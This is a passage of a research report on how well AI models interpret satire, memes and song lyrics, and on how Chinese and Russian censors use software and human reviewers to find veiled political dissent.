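Most research on detecting satire has classified material as satirical or not, according to *SatireDecoder* (2025). Explaining the satirist's point is a different task. *YesBut* (Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested models of the time on 2,547 images, 1,084 of them satirical. The models had to identify the satirical images, explain why they were satirical, and choose the missing half of an image from two options. They did poorly on all three tasks.

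Liang and colleagues tested newer models on several existing benchmarks. One was *HumorDB*, which includes pairs of almost identical images where a small edit to one removes the joke. Another was *MemeQA* (2025), a set of more than 9,000 multiple-choice questions about memes. The table gives the best model's accuracy on each task and the human scores from the original studies.

| Task | Best model | Model | People |
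|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an image is funny (HumorDB) | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| Say whether a meme contains dark humour | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.4% | not given |
| Label someone in a meme as hero, villain or victim | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Choose the moral of a comic | Qwen3.5-27B | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Choose the title of a comic | Qwen3.5-27B | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Choose the right caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon from five | GPT-4o | 82.3% | 94.0% |
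| Fill in a blank about a meme (MemeQA) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.4% | 81.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models are now fairly good at recognition and that interpretation is the main bottleneck. The figures only partly support this. The best model trails people by 10 points at judging whether an image is funny, and by 7 points at choosing a comic's moral. GPT-4o was the best model at matching captions to cartoons, but it scored only 60% at judging whether an image was funny, where guessing would score 50%. So with jokes, as with the Chinese riddles, a model's good score at working out the meaning is little evidence that it would notice that meaning unprompted.

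Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, raised the score for dark humour from 49% to 66% but lowered the MemeQA score from 50% to 38%.

Choosing from a list is much easier than explaining a cartoon from scratch, so these scores probably overstate the models' ability. MemeQA became harder for them when the researchers added "None of the above" to the options. *PunchBench* (2025) rewrites captions to keep or reverse their original meaning, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising familiar wording. It found a significant gap between the leading models and people.

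To understand a comic strip, a model must also follow a story. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,800 comics from seven creators and tests models on tasks that include putting shuffled panels back in order. The best models did this correctly 61% of the time, far less often than people. A model that gets the order wrong may mistake the set-up for the punchline, and so mistake the view the comic attacks for its conclusion.

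These figures are somewhat out of date. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the table, came out in 2024. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems in its tests, though Google's Gemini models could not. Current models would probably beat the scores in the table, but general vision tests can't show by how much.

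### Political memes

There seems to be no benchmark built from editorial cartoons. Political memes are the closest substitute. They also combine a picture with a few words, but they usually reuse a picture whose meaning readers already know.

*IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the last two steps of reading a cartoon. Three annotators labelled 1,410 memes about subjects such as American politics, climate change and feminism. They recorded which groups appeared in each meme, whether its author sided with them, and how it portrayed them, for example as heroes, fools or losers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.79 on whose side the author took, 0.66 on which groups appeared and 0.53 on the portrayal. The researchers dropped nearly 300 memes on which no two annotators agreed, so the final set of 1,110 leaves out the most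 ambiguous ones.

Bollici and colleagues then gave the same task to nine models. The largest models and those that reason before answering did best. Accuracy fell for the less common groups and roles. Background information on how people normally use a picture didn't help the models identify the portrayal, probably because so much depends on how each author adapts the picture.

A meme's source is a strong clue to its stance. In the part of the collection taken from a dataset of misogynistic memes, feminists appear in a derogatory role in 91% of cases, while memes from a feminist forum always show them as wise allies. A model that knew the source could guess the author's opinion without understanding the picture. Platforms usually do know the source, so they may judge stance better than these tests suggest, but relying on it would lead them to misjudge a feminist who reposts a misogynistic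 meme to mock it.

Models also tend to find hidden meanings that aren't there. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models from the Aya, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families on three collections of memes. For the political collection, from the forum 4chan, the models had to identify which of six devices, including irony, metaphor and allusion, each meme used. The largest model in each family found between 82% and 88% of the devices that human annotators had marked, but roughly three-quarters of the labels it attached were wrong. Most of the 495 political memes with no such device still got one to three labels.

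The eight models scored about the same on sarcasm as a program that called every meme sarcastic would have. On 1,500 memes, 696 of them sarcastic, the models had F1 scores between 62.6 and 63.5, and the program would have scored 63.4. The models did better at recognising irony in the political memes, where the best score was 69.8 and a program that called every meme ironic would have scored 56.4.

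Human annotators are an imperfect standard here. Zhou and colleagues found that some memes had the official label "not sarcastic", but both of their human raters accepted a model-generated argument that the memes were sarcastic.

The same raters scored the models' explanations of 90 memes on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the eight models averaged below 2 on whether the explanation conveyed what the poster meant. One meme showed water spilling away before it reached a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. Every model correctly called it a metaphor, which a yes-or-no test would have counted as a success, but they overlooked the spill, and one took the picture to mean that information was being absorbed.

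Calls to action are a more serious problem, because a moderator may treat one as incitement. *ArPoMeme* (2026) tested three models on 549 Arabic political memes, of which about 19 contained a call to action. Llama 3.2 flagged all 549 as containing one. AIN, a model built for Arabic, missed all of the real calls and wrongly flagged about 27 other memes. Its accuracy was still 91.6%, because so few memes contained a call. Llama also marked every meme as hostile, though only about a third were. These are small models, and larger ones might do much better, but small models are the ones a platform can afford to run on every upload.

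Liang and colleagues recommend that safety classifiers consider whether a work criticises a harmful view or promotes it, since cautious filters may otherwise remove legitimate satire. Models would need to make this distinction reliably, and even the annotators of political memes sometimes disagreed about it.

### What a streaming service knows about a song

A streaming service can check a song by matching its audio fingerprint or by examining its metadata, the lyrics the label supplies, or a machine transcript of the recording.

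Metadata includes the title, the artist and any warning label. Spotify's "explicit" label comes from rights-holders, usually the record company or distributor, and Spotify publishes no criteria for it. *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* (2026) compared the label with a language model's scores for about 1,260 songs. The model found sexually explicit content in 623 songs, of which only 167 (26.8%) had the label. It counted songs with any explicit content at all, a stricter standard than most record companies would apply. Still, a service that relies on labels from the people who upload the music will learn little about songs whose makers want to hide the content.

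A model can also guess what a song's lyrics are like without being given them. In *MusicRec* (2026), a model rated songs from only the title and the artist's name. On 2,195 tracks, its ratings for lyrical traits had a correlation of 0.58 with published ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The songs came from a list of the most popular tracks on a music site, so the model had probably seen plenty of writing about them. It would have much less information about a new song by an unknown singer. If the singer is a famous dissident, the model might rely on the singer's reputation and flag even love songs as political.

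Public descriptions of moderation on Spotify mostly cover tasks other than interpreting lyrics. The Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Prescription for Harm* (2026), a US congressional report on podcasts that advertised drugs, describes lists of drug names and slang, checks for links between offending accounts, and AI review of new podcasts, with people deciding the unclear cases. The measures Spotify announced for music in September 2025 address spam, misleading metadata and imitation of singers' voices.

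### Mishearing the words

When nobody has supplied the lyrics, software has to transcribe them. Singing is harder to transcribe than speech because singers stretch syllables and instruments drown out consonants. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct lyrics.

*VietLyrics* (2025) found an error rate of 49.2% on Vietnamese songs for LyricWhiz, a leading system that nobody had tested on Vietnamese before. Versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper that the researchers trained on Vietnamese songs cut this to about 24%. The best of them worked about equally well for most dialects, which is encouraging, though the result covers only one language. In *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026), a version of Whisper trained on Greek songs got a third of the words wrong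 when the accompaniment was left in.

For moderation, which words a model gets wrong matters more than how many. The Greek study sorted 200 errors made by its best model. In about a quarter, the model replaced a word with a similar-sounding one, such as "old men" for "hand" or "money" for "pity". In another quarter, it put the breaks between words in the wrong place, often producing nonsense. A further 12% involved small grammatical words, such as *mi* ("don't") and *de* ("not"), which the model dropped in fast passages or added where nobody had sung them. If the model drops *mi* from "don't shoot", the transcript of a song against police violence appears to call for it.

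Speech recognition programs also differ in the kinds of errors they make. On Japanese pop songs, *IdolSongsJp Corpus* (2025) found that Whisper tended to add text that wasn't in the lyrics, while a Conformer, another type of recogniser, tended to leave text out. A keyword filter applied to Whisper's transcripts would therefore be more likely to flag a singer for words nobody sang, while one applied to the Conformer's would be more likely to miss a forbidden name.

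Engineers can separate the voice from the instruments before transcribing. *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) found that better separation reduced the number of wrong words, but that flaws in the separated audio made Whisper skip some vocals. It also found that Whisper did much better with longer passages than with single lines, so a short clip of a protest song on a video site may be harder to transcribe than the full track.

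Each of these tests centers on one language, so they are little guide to how well machines understand a rapper who switches between two languages in a verse. Such switching is common, and machines have trouble with it even in written text.

### Taking lyrics literally

Even when a system has accurate lyrics, interpreting them is still a problem. *Break it Down for Me* (2017) studied explanations that fans had written for lyrics on the website Genius and found that a large share of them depended on context and background knowledge. The systems of the time could do little more than paraphrase.

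Current models are much better, but they seem to share the same weaknesses. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) compared human and model ratings of the emotions in lyrics. The models agreed with one another more than with people on whether a lyric was positive or negative, and had the most difficulty where the emotion was metaphorical or depended on culture. Using a second model to check the first therefore helps less than one might hope. For lyrics of one to three words, models disagreed with one another more than people did, which is a problem for protest songs with a short chorus.

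There is also some doubt about how well models interpret metaphor in general. Sanchez-Bayona (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested models on several collections of ordinary text and found that sentence length and shared wording between the text and the question affected their answers more than the presence of a metaphor did. A model may therefore explain a metaphor correctly because the question repeats some of the metaphor's words.

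Adding the sound of a song helps a little. *Interpreting Song Lyrics with an Audio-Informed Pre-trained Language Model* (2022) trained a model on 56,470 examples to write interpretations of songs. With audio as well as lyrics, its score for word overlap with listeners' interpretations rose from 40.0 to 42.1. But word overlap is a crude measure, since "he mourns the king" and "he mocks the king" share most of their words. In *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding*, Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to scoring descriptions of comics by their similarity to a reference text.

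A literal reading could harm a singer most when the lyrics are violent, and no published test seems to measure how often models mistake such lyrics for threats. Most of the related research concerns drill, a style of rap that British police have blamed for gang violence. It uses sentiment analysis, which scores wording as positive or negative and can't tell a narrator's threat from the singer's own. *Examining UK drill music through sentiment trajectory analysis* (2019) identifies the genre's specialised language as a particular difficulty.

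*Violent music vs violence and music* (Kleinberg and McFarlane, 2020) compared drill lyrics with London police records of three kinds of violent crime and found no meaningful relationship. If anything, the lyrics had become more positive over time. Citywide figures can't show whether a particular song was a threat, but they are a good reason not to treat violent wording as evidence of violence.

Sexual content has had more attention. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) trains a model on 100 Spanish-language reggaeton and trap songs and proposes connecting it to streaming services to analyse songs in real time. It leaves censorship and cultural bias for later research.

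No one seems to have published a test on political songs either. Results on ordinary lyrics still help predict transcription errors, because software that drops "don't" from a love song will presumably drop it from a protest song. They are a poor guide to interpretation, since most writers of love songs want strangers to understand them. A proper test would need songs written to get past a censor, along with details of who sang them, when and to whom.

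## How does China automate the search for veiled dissent?

In China, companies do most of the day-to-day censoring. The government decides what is forbidden and punishes platforms that let it through, so platforms use software to screen huge amounts of material and hire people to judge what the software can't. Language models are now part of this work. But the best-known evidence that anyone has used one to look for veiled criticism is a leaked dataset, and nobody has established who owned it or what it was for.

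### From word lists to language models

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces Chinese censorship from the Great Firewall, which operates at the network level, to controls inside services such as TOM-Skype and WeChat. TOM-Skype, a Chinese version of Skype, checked chat messages against a list of forbidden words. Such lists are inexpensive to run, but a pun like "river crab" gets past them until somebody adds it.

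Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* how staff at government agencies and technology firms used to read and delete posts by hand. Eventually there were too many users for that to work (1.05 billion by 2023). WeChat, Weibo (a microblog site) and Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok) then adopted software that scans text, photos and videos.

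The word lists still seem to be in use. At a military parade in September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message showed on the sender's desktop but vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A second user who tried the phrase found the same. Software almost certainly blocked the message, probably by matching the phrase. Somebody at WeChat's owner, Tencent, or in the government had presumably understood the joke and chosen the phrase after the broadcast, though it isn't known who. That would explain how a simple list could stop a joke that was only days old.

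An industry that monitors public opinion grew up alongside censorship. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) dates "public opinion monitoring" to 2007, when parents looking for missing children exposed slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi province and online anger spread faster than censors could contain it. State media, universities and private firms began selling reports on what people were saying, and a few years later local governments made up 57% of the clients. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), firms in this industry now use AI and large-scale data analysis, and some have started working on Western social media. Their analysts want to know about angry posts whether or not anyone deletes them, and the leaked dataset appears to come from this monitoring side of the system.

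### The regulator and the companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, works largely through campaigns called *Qinglang*, or "clear and bright". In an article translated by Cowhig (2026), Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, reports that more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items, about 450,000 a day, and led to action against 170 million accounts. The total covers everything "illegal and undesirable", so it doesn't show how much veiled dissent the campaigns found or how much of it software detected.

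According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the authorities in Beijing directed platforms to upgrade their review systems to better detect new variants of banned material, as part of a campaign against the misuse of AI. Weibo, Douyin and others expanded their databases of known violations. The campaign targeted faked faces, false information and vulgar content, but a platform could use the same upgrades to look for political puns.

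Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that this arrangement has created a market for moderation tools. Every platform has to police its users, but small platforms can't afford to build the tools, so large ones sell them.

The government sets limits on chatbots' error rates. Under a 2025 national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, a model must refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5% of those on permitted subjects, such as neutral history. If a refusal counts as a flag, that means a recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate below 5%. There seem to be no similar public targets for moderating users' posts. A platform that the regulator punishes for missing forbidden posts has a strong reason to remove too much, though annoying its users also hurts it.

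### The leaked dataset

In March 2025 the American technology site TechCrunch reported on a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, had found on an unsecured server in China. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset was 300 gigabytes and contained 133,000 pieces of content, along with instructions for a language model on how to classify them.

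China Media Project examined a small part of the data. Each article came with the same prompt, which addressed the model as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to put the article in one of 38 categories, from sports and culture to politics. The stated aim was to filter information for public opinion monitoring. The three categories labelled "highest priority" were military matters, social developments and current affairs. When the researchers gave the prompt to Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, it returned a category in a format that other programs can read.

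The accounts that mention satire as a target all go back to one TechCrunch report, so they don't corroborate one another. That report described an instruction to watch for historical analogies that comment on present-day political figures. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) summarises TechCrunch's analysis and lists political satire among the targets, along with corruption, Taiwan and labour disputes. *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* mentions satire about current leaders. China Media Project says Taiwan was the only explicit example in any of the 38 categories, which is hard to reconcile with a specific instruction about satire. Perhaps the prompt existed in more than one version, or the two teams meant different things by an example.

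A Chinese censor would have reason to worry about historical analogies. In 1965 Mao's allies attacked a play by the historian Wu Han about an honest Ming dynasty official, calling it a veiled criticism of Mao. The attack helped start the Cultural Revolution. Whether Wu Han meant the play that way is still disputed.

### The tree and the monkeys

TechCrunch singled out an anecdote about how fleeting power is, which used the idiom "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" (*shù dǎo húsūn sàn*), meaning that hangers-on desert a patron who loses power. The idiom is usually traced to a twelfth-century political satire. A courtier had risen by attaching himself to the chancellor Qin Hui, and when Qin died, a relative sent the courtier a mocking composition with that title. People now also use the idiom about bankrupt companies and broken-up gangs.

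A keyword list that included the idiom would also flag a good deal of business news. A language model can interpret the idiom's general meaning, which is in the dictionary, but identifying the person the tree stands for is harder. If the anecdote is about a minister who died centuries ago, a model could reasonably classify it as culture. To classify it as dissent, the model has to infer that the writer means someone alive.

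The date might help if the anecdote appeared in a week of rumours about a leader's health. The author's other posts or the comments underneath might help too. A model given only a prompt and an article has little of this background. Similar background helped a lot in the allegory tests by Ahuja and colleagues.

The model would also have to identify the writer's attitude. A loyal newspaper could use the same idiom about the cronies of an official Xi has purged, to praise the anti-corruption drive.

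TechCrunch took the anecdote as a sign that the system was looking for subtle dissent. It may have been, but the anecdote's presence in the data is weak evidence of that. If a model had not yet sorted the articles, the anecdote was there because somebody had collected it along with the sports news, and nothing had yet flagged it as dissent.

### What nobody knows about it

Sources differ on whether the items were still waiting to be sorted. Apostol describes "flagged examples", *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* describes "labeled examples", and China Media Project describes articles that still "require labeling". At least some may already have had labels, because China Media Project found stories about officials jailed for corruption under both social developments and current affairs. Both accounts could also be true, since engineers often have a large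 model label texts and then use the labels to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

The builder is also unknown. The server had a link to Baidu, but Baidu rents out servers, so a customer could have put the data there. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source, though parts of its article treat the data as Baidu's. China Media Project also could not tell whether a company had invented the categories or a regulator had imposed them.

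There is no public evidence that anyone put the system into service, and no known removal can be traced to it. No error rate has been published. The corruption stories that landed in two categories are a hint that its labels were inconsistent, but there is little other evidence about its accuracy. A label didn't necessarily mean the government objected to a story, since the priority categories also included stories it liked, such as one about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers on their Himalayan border.

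Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions "would significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state control. His forecast seems right, because a model that can sort 133,000 articles by subject saves a lot of reading even if it misses every allegory.

### Satire goes to the human queue

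Baidu's commercial products are better documented. Ryan and colleagues describe a "Content Censoring Platform" that estimates the probability that each upload breaks the rules, then blocks it, slows its spread or queues it for review depending on the score. A companion product sorts the queue by risk for human reviewers. According to Baidu, these reviewers handle satire, coded speech and language that depends on context. Their decisions are then used to train the system, so a pun that one reviewer catches may help the software catch later ones.

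Tencent sells a similar service, Tianyu, which it also uses on WeChat. Another Tencent system gives users risk scores, with heavier penalties for repeat offenders. A censor could use these scores to decide whose posts to search first. The system's office version can check nicknames, personal signatures and group chats. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, screens videos before recommending them widely and can rank risky ones lower, possibly without their makers ever finding out.

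Most of this information comes from the sellers, who have reason to make their products sound good. The job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected are better evidence, because companies don't usually hire staff they don't need. In a sample of about 100 from 2025, employers asked for "political acumen" and a strong sense for news. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840), and most of the jobs required a bachelor's degree. Reviewers were also expected to tell engineers about false positives, false negatives and new slang. Managers, who were paid 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, had to anticipate new memes and coded political speech.

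Ryan and colleagues argue that human reviewers are still needed because software struggles with political nuance, changing propaganda priorities and shifting red lines. They expect better technology to reduce that need, and models have improved a great deal since those advertisements appeared. But a better grasp of language only helps with nuance, and somebody still has to update the model when a new topic becomes sensitive. Law adds that frightened citizens leave fewer examples to train on, an idea that the political scientist Eddie Yang has tested by experiment. Graduates who spend all day online can also spot new jokes, and they are cheap to hire at $420 a month.

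China's roughly 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are too few to interest companies that build models for 1.4 billion people. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly, so platforms advertise for human reviewers who read these languages. The state is funding a longer-term solution at Minzu University of China in Beijing, where a laboratory says it is developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean and wants to use them to monitor posts, including pictures, emoticons and videos. It is not known how well these models would handle a Tibetan pun.

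A platform that can't check posts in a language can use a cruder method and avoid a lot of trouble by discouraging people from using that language. The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, says that people who livestream in Tibetan, or just display Tibetan script, often receive warnings, lose visibility or get banned. The group relies on users' reports, and it is unknown whether software, staff or an official order was behind these restrictions.

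### A sheet of paper with nothing on it

In November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, in China's far west, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that Covid lockdown measures had stopped residents from escaping. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on university campuses, and many people held up blank sheets of white paper.

The blank sheets were a pure example of conspicuous silence. In an old Soviet joke, a man hands out blank leaflets in the street, and when someone asks why nothing is written on them, he replies that everybody knows already. Everyone likewise knew what would have been written on the sheets and why it wasn't.

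Software that extracts text from pictures finds none on a blank sheet. An image classifier can detect people holding paper, but people also do that in exam halls. Hash matching can't flag a new photograph. Conversation about the protest was the easiest target because people had to name it, and Weibo blocked a hashtag about the "white paper exercise". It isn't public whether an official had asked Weibo to do so. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC told companies including Tencent and ByteDance to add staff to their censorship teams, so at least part of the response was a government order for more human reviewers. Law sees the episode as evidence that the authorities are slow to respond to new forms of protest.

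Censors might catch a coded phrase more quickly the second time it appears. Chinese engineers told Initium Media, an outlet founded in Hong Kong, that chasing euphemisms was a game of "Whac-a-Mole". In an example that Ryan and colleagues repeat, someone asked Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, and the chatbot ended the conversation. The description matches Winnie-the-Pooh, which has long been used as code for Xi Jinping.

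The ASPI team also asked chatbots to describe 160 pictures on subjects that are sensitive in China, including 11 from the blank-paper protests, and 40 control pictures, which mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' movement. Alibaba's model Qwen, running on the company's international service, answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive pictures and failed to answer 15% of those with control pictures. The same model answered every prompt with a control picture when an American company hosted it, so the extra refusals probably came from a filter that Alibaba had put around the model.

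A filter that reacts to any protest doesn't have to detect what the paper means. It only has to detect a street full of people, so it also blocks pictures of Indian farmers protesting. However, the test measured how chatbots describe pictures, and a platform's filter for users' posts may be quite different.

### Three songs

"Fragile", released in October 2021 by the Malaysian rapper Namewee and the Australian singer Kimberley Chen, sounds like a love song apologising to someone easily hurt, but it is aimed at the "little pinks", young nationalists who attack China's critics online. A line about swallowing the apple and cutting off the pineapple refers to *Apple Daily*, a Hong Kong newspaper that had closed under government pressure, and to China's ban on Taiwanese pineapples. Within days Weibo had blocked both singers' accounts, citing laws and regulations, and the song was missing from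 Chinese music services. Platforms carried out these restrictions, but no order to do so has become public, and no public evidence shows whether software detected the song. Software was hardly needed, since the video was a huge hit on YouTube and the nationalists it targeted had noticed it.

The second song came out of an argument about jobs. In a 1919 story by Lu Xun, Kong Yiji is a penniless failed scholar who won't take off his long gown, the mark of an educated man. In early 2023, when about one in five young people in the cities were out of work, graduates began comparing themselves to Kong. The state broadcaster CCTV replied that Kong's trouble was his refusal to give up his airs and improve his life by working. A musician on the video site Bilibili answered with "Sunny, Cheerful Kong Yiji", a bouncy tune that mocks this advice. The video soon disappeared. Bilibili must have taken it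 down or let somebody else do so, but it is unknown whether a machine, an employee or an official started the process.

Dao Lang's "Luocha Haishi," by contrast, stayed up after its release in July 2023 and became a sensation, though claims of several billion plays are probably inflated. It takes its title from a tale by the Qing dynasty writer Pu Songling about a country where ugliness counts as beauty and the ugliest men get the highest posts. The lyrics describe a donkey who doesn't know he is a donkey. Dao Lang writes the animal as two characters, 马户, which combine to form the character for "donkey" (驴). Many listeners decided that he was getting back at celebrity singers who had sneered at his music years earlier, while others heard a satire on the whole country.

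In theory, "Luocha Haishi" best fits an instruction to look for historical analogies, because it uses an old story about bad rulers and leaves the audience to identify the modern ones. If software flagged it, nobody acted. The obvious explanation is that millions of people already believed a harmless reading of the song, and banning it would have suggested to them that the government saw itself in the donkey. The other two songs had targets that everybody could name, the nationalists in one and the state broadcaster's advice in the other.

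Three songs are too few to prove this, and their singers also differ. Namewee is a foreigner who was already notorious for provocation, while Dao Lang was a popular singer with no record as a dissident. Still, it is easy to confuse how hard a song is for a machine to interpret with how dangerous a censor considers it. "Luocha Haishi" is probably the hardest of the three for a machine to interpret, but a song with an uncertain target may survive even when the censor understands it.

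### Rules against obscurity

Another way to deal with coded writing is to ban it. The company Weibo tried this first. In July 2022 it announced a crackdown on homophones and "misspelled" words, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. The announcement became a trending topic, with more than 180 million views.

The state followed on 11 October 2024, when the CAC and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign to standardise language online. The notice, translated in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, covers distorted "pronunciation, form, and meaning", invented jargon and the abuse of "obscure expressions", especially on trending lists and front pages. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) reports that the official purpose was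 to protect minors, but experts cited in Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* thought the aim was to curb Generation Z slang.

Both could be true, since much of the slang is ordinary teenage slang. PEN International's *China* (2024) treated the campaign as more censorship and called on the government to stop silencing dissent online. China Digital Times reports that many Chinese users instead blamed the censors and the big platforms for the slang, since people who can't write the normal word for something have to find another one.

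A ban on obscurity is much easier to automate than a search for veiled criticism, because software only has to detect strange spellings and abbreviations that aren't in the dictionary, not work out what a post means. Writers also can no longer escape by denying the hidden meaning. If platforms enforce the ban strictly, it will produce many false positives among people who are only playing with language. Dao Lang's donkey, written as two characters, would be an obvious violation. Software checking for odd spellings would miss an allegory in plain, correctly spelled Chinese, although a human reviewer could still call it obscure.

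Later campaigns have kept parts of this. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes a two-month drive that the CAC began in September 2025 against content that spreads pessimism. The drive targeted mood, and a sincere complaint about one's boss could count. The closest successor on wordplay is a 13-item "negative list" for influencers. Xu's *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors* (2026) reports that the list bars the deliberate misuse of language and crude jokes or memes. In June 2026 the CAC turned to account names. According to the International Campaign for Tibet's *China launches three-month crackdown on the internet* (2026), one of the four targets was prohibited information embedded in a name, where a few coded characters might otherwise go unnoticed beside every post.

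That same month brought new rules for content creators and a reminder that the police can act without these automated systems. Zheng (2026) reports in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* that cyber police punished two people who had mocked a village official over a pair of "gold" earrings.

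## How do Russian regulators and companies screen songs, books and memes?

Russia's censorship agency, Roskomnadzor, does much of the searching for forbidden speech itself and then orders companies to remove what it finds, whereas Chinese companies search their own platforms. Russian streaming services, bookshops and publishers also run their own checks, some of them with AI, and a drug law that took effect in March 2026 has made them more cautious.

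Most of what outsiders know about Roskomnadzor's software comes from a hack. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a Belarusian hacker group, said they had broken into the General Radio Frequency Centre, the Roskomnadzor subsidiary that monitors the internet. They passed its files to journalists, and the investigative outlet IStories received more than two million documents, images and emails. The centre confirmed the attack but denied that the hackers had reached classified information. The files are good evidence of what the centre wanted, but most date from 2020 to 2022, so they are much weaker evidence of what it can do now.

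### Clean Internet

The centre's older programs searched for keywords and produced "cards" that each described a possible violation, and an employee accepted or rejected each one. According to IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine*, one analyst reported in July 2022 that she had drawn up at least 100 cards a day and had also looked for banned anime films.

Clean Internet, which the centre began developing in 2020, was supposed to replace the keyword lists with neural networks and eventually cover the whole Russian-language internet apart from streaming services. According to *Inside Russia's internet monitoring* (Litavrin and Frenkel, 2023), its two main inputs were Yandex's search engine and a program that copied posts from VKontakte, Russia's biggest social network, and several other sites. Yandex at first allowed the centre 1,000 automated searches a day and refused to raise the limit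 for free, but by 2021 the limit was 300,000. The company denies giving the agency special treatment.

A neural network called the Unified Analysis Module was then meant to detect violations, such as extremism, calls to join rallies, "LGBT propaganda" and insults to state symbols. In January 2022 the centre compared the module with its keyword lists. The percentages below seem to measure precision, as judged by human reviewers.

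| Subject | Neural network | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% |
| Islamic State | 14% | 27% |
| Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group | 20% | 30% |

The network was far better than the lists at finding child pornography but worse at finding material about the two political organisations. About six in seven of its flags for Islamic State were wrong, perhaps because news reports about the group use the same names as its propaganda. The comparison is rough because the centre tested the lists on social networks and apparently ran the module on search results.

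Veiled criticism of a president should be harder to detect than support for a named organisation. The centre planned for its neural networks to detect insults to the president and "fakes" about the state by 2023, and in the summer of 2022 its staff were labelling opposition posts to train them. IStories found no sign in the files that the networks had learned to do this. The centre had already begun looking for dissent without neural networks on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, when it set Clean Internet to search for calls to "illegal rallies" about the war. That search probably relied on keywords, with employees checking the results.

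### Putin as a crab

In 2008 Putin told journalists that he had worked for eight years "like a galley slave", in Russian *kak rab na galerakh*. Said quickly, *kak rab* sounds like *krab*, "crab", and Russians have drawn him as a crab ever since.

IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* reports that the centre's employees had to look for pictures of Putin as a crab, a moth (said to be an old nickname), a vampire or a woman, among many others. The censors knew the pun behind the crab drawings, but software without that information would detect only a crustacean with a man's face. People did this search, and there is no evidence that software could do it.

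The centre searched text by hand and with Brand Analytics, a commercial monitoring service. The search terms included "Putler", "bald dwarf" and "Little Zaches". Zaches is a dwarf in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann who gets credit for other people's achievements because of a fairy's spell. A satirical puppet show on Russian television cast Putin in the role in 2000. Viewers had to work out the allegory at first, but after years of repetition a censor could search for the name. Another term was "palace", presumably because of the Black Sea mansion that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny said was Putin's. That term would also match many unrelated articles, such as those about state visits.

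Much of this work led to reports instead of removals. Employees sent Roskomnadzor summaries of what people were saying about Putin, and other reports went to the presidential administration and the security services. In the autumn of 2022, when criticism peaked, employees found just over 1,000 critical messages a week. That must have been a tiny fraction of the total in a country with more than 100 million internet users. The centre's guidelines limited reports to the most prominent topics, so a joke that stayed within a small group had a good chance of going unnoticed.

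### Oculus and the NATO emblem

The centre wanted a system called Oculus to take over the search for images. An internal specification listed what it should find, including "photoshops, demotivators, cartoons, caricatures" of President Putin and comparisons of him with Hitler or a werewolf. A demotivator is a parody of a motivational poster. Officials added the items on insulting the president a week before the invasion.

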